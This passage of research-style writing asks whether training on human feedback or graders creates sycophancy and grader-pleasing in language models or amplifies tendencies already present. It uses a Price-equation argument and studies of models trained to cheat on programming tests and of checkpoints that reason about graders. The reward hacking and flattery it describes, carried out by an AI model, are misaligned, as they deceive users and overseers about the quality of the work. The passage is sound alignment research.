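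The evidence conflicts on whether models flatter users before they are trained on human feedback. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) found that larger models more often repeated a user's views back to them, and that pretrained models did so about as much as models trained on human feedback. That would favor selection. But the blogger nostalgebraist ran a similar test on OpenAI's pretrained models in 2023 and found no such tendency at any size.

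A rise in a trait during training cannot show whether training created the trait or amplified it, because selection alone can produce a steep rise. If a fraction $q$ of a model's responses show the trait, the covariance in the Price equation is $q(1-q)(w_1-w_0)$, where $w_1$ and $w_0$ are the average factors for responses with and without the trait. Suppose the trait starts in one response in a thousand and each update multiplies its odds by 1.1. After 40 updates it appears in about 4 percent of responses, and after 100 in about 93 percent. Someone who tested only the early and late versions might wrongly conclude that training had created the trait, when the model already showed it occasionally.

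If $q$ is zero, the change is also zero. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* confirmed this in its simulation, where a trait that no action displayed could neither rise nor fall. A real network is less constrained than a table of fixed actions, since reinforcing one response also changes others, and a new behavior can develop from several old ones. Still, both readings require that the model already produce some behavior for training to reinforce, even if only rarely.

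Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* emphasizes the starting point for a related reason, which the research group calls "rich-get-richer" dynamics. In the formula, one source of these dynamics is that a rare trait gains far fewer percentage points per update than a moderately common one. Two models trained to cheat on programming tests fit the pattern. Højmark and colleagues received them from Redwood Research, another safety group, and compared how they and the original models chose between two ways of writing loops. The average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 afterwards in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The model that started with the stronger leaning gained more, although the documents were about OpenAI's graders and may have been less relevant to Kimi.

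The o3 checkpoints provide some evidence for selection. In separate tests that asked models to choose between a grader and someone else, the early and late checkpoints mentioned graders in their reasoning about equally often, in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts. The concept was evidently available early, and its influence grew when the model had learned from documents what the grader wanted. But even the early checkpoint had already had some reinforcement learning, and Højmark and colleagues did not test the pretrained model.

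Measurements inside models suggest the opposite. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 had distinct internal representations for tasks that were easy to cheat on and tasks that were not. The distinction became sharper during training, so it was not fully prominent at the start. Fine-tuning can also strengthen a model's representation of the truth, as it did when Burns and colleagues trained student models on faulty labels. They connect this result with earlier work in which models trained on biased labels gave very biased answers but represented the right ones surprisingly well. Training on approval could therefore make the truth easier to read from a model's internals and still train the model to give different answers.

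Burns and colleagues probed their fine-tuned students only for the correct answers. To separate the two readings, researchers would also need to probe for the supervisor's opinion and measure how much each concept affects behavior. They would need to do this on the pretrained model and again at intervals during training. Outside researchers could use Olmo's published checkpoints, though a model in which the grader's influence does grow would be a better subject.
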